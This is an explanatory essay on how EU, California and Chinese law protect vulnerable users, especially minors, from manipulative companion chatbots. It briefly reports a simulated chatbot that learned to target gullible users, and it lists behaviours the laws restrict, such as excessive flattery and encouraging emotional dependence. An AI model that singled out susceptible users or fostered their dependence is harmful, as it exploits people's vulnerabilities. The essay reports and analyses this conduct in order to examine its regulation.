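Legislators who regulate influence have had to choose whose reaction counts. Article 5 of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 normally uses the *average consumer*. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort that person's economic behaviour. Material distortion means impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a transaction they would not otherwise have made. If a company directs a practice at a particular group, the test uses the average member of that group.

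Article 5(3) adds a rule for vulnerable consumers. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this. Courts then judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group.

This is close to replacing an average treatment effect with a conditional one, and it can likewise miss large effects on a few members of the group. An advertisement that persuaded 2% of 14-year-olds to spend all their savings and left the rest indifferent would not distort the behaviour of the average 14-year-old. A lawyer could argue that the 2% are themselves a vulnerable group, but would have to show that they are clearly identifiable.

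The foreseeability condition affects companies' incentives to measure how vulnerable their customers are. A trader who has calculated a vulnerability score for each customer can hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable. But the test also covers what a trader should have foreseen, so avoiding the calculation is not a complete defence.

The directive concerns transactions. The European Commission's 2021 guidance interprets these broadly, including even a decision to keep browsing a feed, and treats the listed causes of vulnerability as examples. But a chatbot that gradually makes someone less interested in seeing friends may never lead to a decision that the directive covers.

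### Exploiting vulnerabilities under the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies more directly to chatbots. It prohibits an AI system that exploits vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" if four further conditions hold:

- The system has the objective or the effect of changing behaviour.
- The change is a material distortion.
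- It affects the vulnerable person or someone belonging to the vulnerable group.
- It causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

This test does not refer to an average member of the group, so a severe effect on one disabled user could count even if most disabled users were unaffected. The test also covers effects as well as objectives, which matters because a chatbot trained on user approval can learn to single out susceptible users without anyone intending it.

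However, the list of vulnerabilities is narrower than the directive's and omits credulity. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, temporary circumstances such as unemployment or debt can count as a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines exclude loneliness and grievances, on the grounds that anyone can experience them. This provision therefore doesn't cover a lonely adult with a steady job and no disability, although loneliness is one of the characteristics companion chatbots are most likely to appeal to.

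The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation would often fall outside that provision too, because it learned to target users who were gullible or who liked red, and neither trait is on the list. But Article 5(1)(a) bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, whoever the victim is, so exploiting a lonely or gullible person could still be illegal.

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Proving a case would be difficult, because an authority would have to connect the system to a change in behaviour and that change to significant harm.

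### California's move from known minors to all users

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), protects some users more than others, depending on what the company knows about them. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. For every user, the operator must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide and must refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It must also tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would think otherwise.

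The law adds three duties towards a user whom the operator "knows is a minor". The operator must always disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Most of these rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The extra duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks its users' ages has fewer duties.

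A second law removes that incentive. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that his parents have sued OpenAI, but that the company publicly supported the bill.

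According to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators will be able to either determine users' ages, mainly from information from the device's operating system, or give all users the protections meant for children. A company that would rather not collect ages can therefore adopt something like Rose's population strategy, but the children's limits will also apply to its adult users unless it actually knows that they are adults.

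Those limits are considerable. By default, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications or lasting memory of earlier conversations, though the memory rule has exceptions for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change the defaults. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing certain things with a child, including:

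- expressing romantic interest or claiming to be conscious
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- using excessive flattery
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often.

These rules change what all children are exposed to, so the company does not have to work out which ones are susceptible. Turning off memory also removes some of the information that a chatbot could use to single out the susceptible ones. The law also prohibits companies from using personal information from a child's conversations to target advertisements, or for anything beyond what is necessary to provide the service, keep it safe or comply with the law. It is not obvious from the text whether training a model on a child's thumbs up counts as "necessary".

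Individual prediction is still used in emergencies. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify the parent through a linked account or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline. The operator does not have to notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. Because many alarms about rare events are false, the helpline is a sensible alternative to notifying a parent.

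Under the law's definition, psychological harm must be severe and reasonably foreseeable to a "reasonable child", which raises the problem of averages again. A company could read this as permission to assess only a typical child's reaction and overlook an unusually susceptible child.

The timetable also leaves a gap. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that most of its requirements begin on 1 July. The section that deletes the earlier duties towards known minors takes effect in January. So, as the two laws are written, neither will specifically require companies to remind children to take breaks during those six months. The suicide protocol will continue to apply.

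The ages may be unreliable. Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* describes a companion law that requires operating systems to prompt for age information during account setup and to give apps, on request, the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. If the operating system relies on what people enter, a child who enters a false birth year can pass as an adult in every app on the device.

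### Proving that one person was harmed

Both California laws let individuals sue. Anyone injured by a violation of the 2025 law can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The new law lets a child sue for actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Public prosecutors can also seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

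A child who sues has to show that the violation caused the harm, which is a claim about an individual treatment effect. Research can usually estimate only average effects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 25% of people with a warm chatbot came to like it less while growing sadder to leave it, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. If the warm versions never prevented this pattern, they caused it in 4 of every 25 people who showed it, or 16%. A court that asks whether the chatbot was more likely than not the cause would need a probability above 50%. On the same assumption, the chatbot would have to more than double the rate. A chatbot could therefore harm many people, none of whom could prove it from these figures alone. They would need evidence about their own case, such as messages in which the chatbot encouraged what they later did.

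Cases about the design of a whole product avoid part of this difficulty. Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit by 29 states, including California, which accused it of deliberately making its products addictive to children. The settlement could cost Meta up to $18 billion and requires stronger protections for children. The case concerned social media, but it shows that authorities can act on a design without first identifying each child it affected.

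### China's rules for human-like AI

China protects everyone and gives extra protection to people of particular ages. Its interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists the Cyberspace Administration of China among the five agencies that issued them.

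The measures cover services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they require safety assessments and steps to prevent addiction, and give extra protection to minors and elderly people. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), published when the government issued the rules in April, reports that services must not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits.

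Including elderly people reflects the fact that susceptibility does not end at 18, but the category is very broad. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half are "empty-nesters" whose children have left home, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Many of them presumably have full social lives, while a lonely 40-year-old gets only the protections that apply to everyone.

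Providers need personal information to apply the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* lists an age verification requirement under Article 14, and Digital Policy Alert also records that service agreements must collect details such as users' ages and guardians. A provider would therefore hold a record of which users are children and who is responsible for them, alongside their most personal conversations. That record helps the provider protect children, but it would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

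### What is missing from the evidence on minors

Age-based rules assume that chatbots affect minors more than adults, or that the same effect does them more harm. Built In, a technology news site, cites survey figures showing that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions and that more than half of respondents use them regularly. These figures depend on what counts as a companion, which can include ChatGPT when someone uses it for personal conversations.

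A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven Chinese provinces found that over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking independently, according to Just Security. A single survey cannot show whether AI made them dependent, or whether children are more susceptible than adults who use AI in the same way.

Randomised experiments could test whether a warm chatbot affects a 14-year-old more than a 24-year-old, whether the difference disappears at 16 or at 20, and whether a daily limit of two hours prevents any harm. But Chen and colleagues' persuasion experiments and Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial enrolled only adults. Statistical methods can't make up for the missing data. A causal forest trained on adults would have to extrapolate to predict how a 14-year-old would respond, and 14-year-olds may respond quite differently.

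Character.AI's ban took open-ended chat away from 17-year-olds but left it available to 18-year-olds, who are otherwise similar. Researchers who had measured both groups' loneliness before and after November 2025 could estimate the ban's effect without an experiment by comparing how each group changed. The estimate would be reliable for people close to 18 if few of the younger group lied about their age, but it would provide little evidence about 13-year-olds.

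Researchers could also randomise the protections, which is easier to justify than exposing children to a chatbot suspected of harming them. Once California's limits begin, a company could get consent from parents and children and limit a random half of its teenage users to one hour a day instead of two. Detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness would take about 1,570 teenagers in each half. Testing whether the shorter limit helped teenagers more than adults would take about 12,500 people, half of them teenagers and half adults, if the two effects differed by 0.1 standard deviations.
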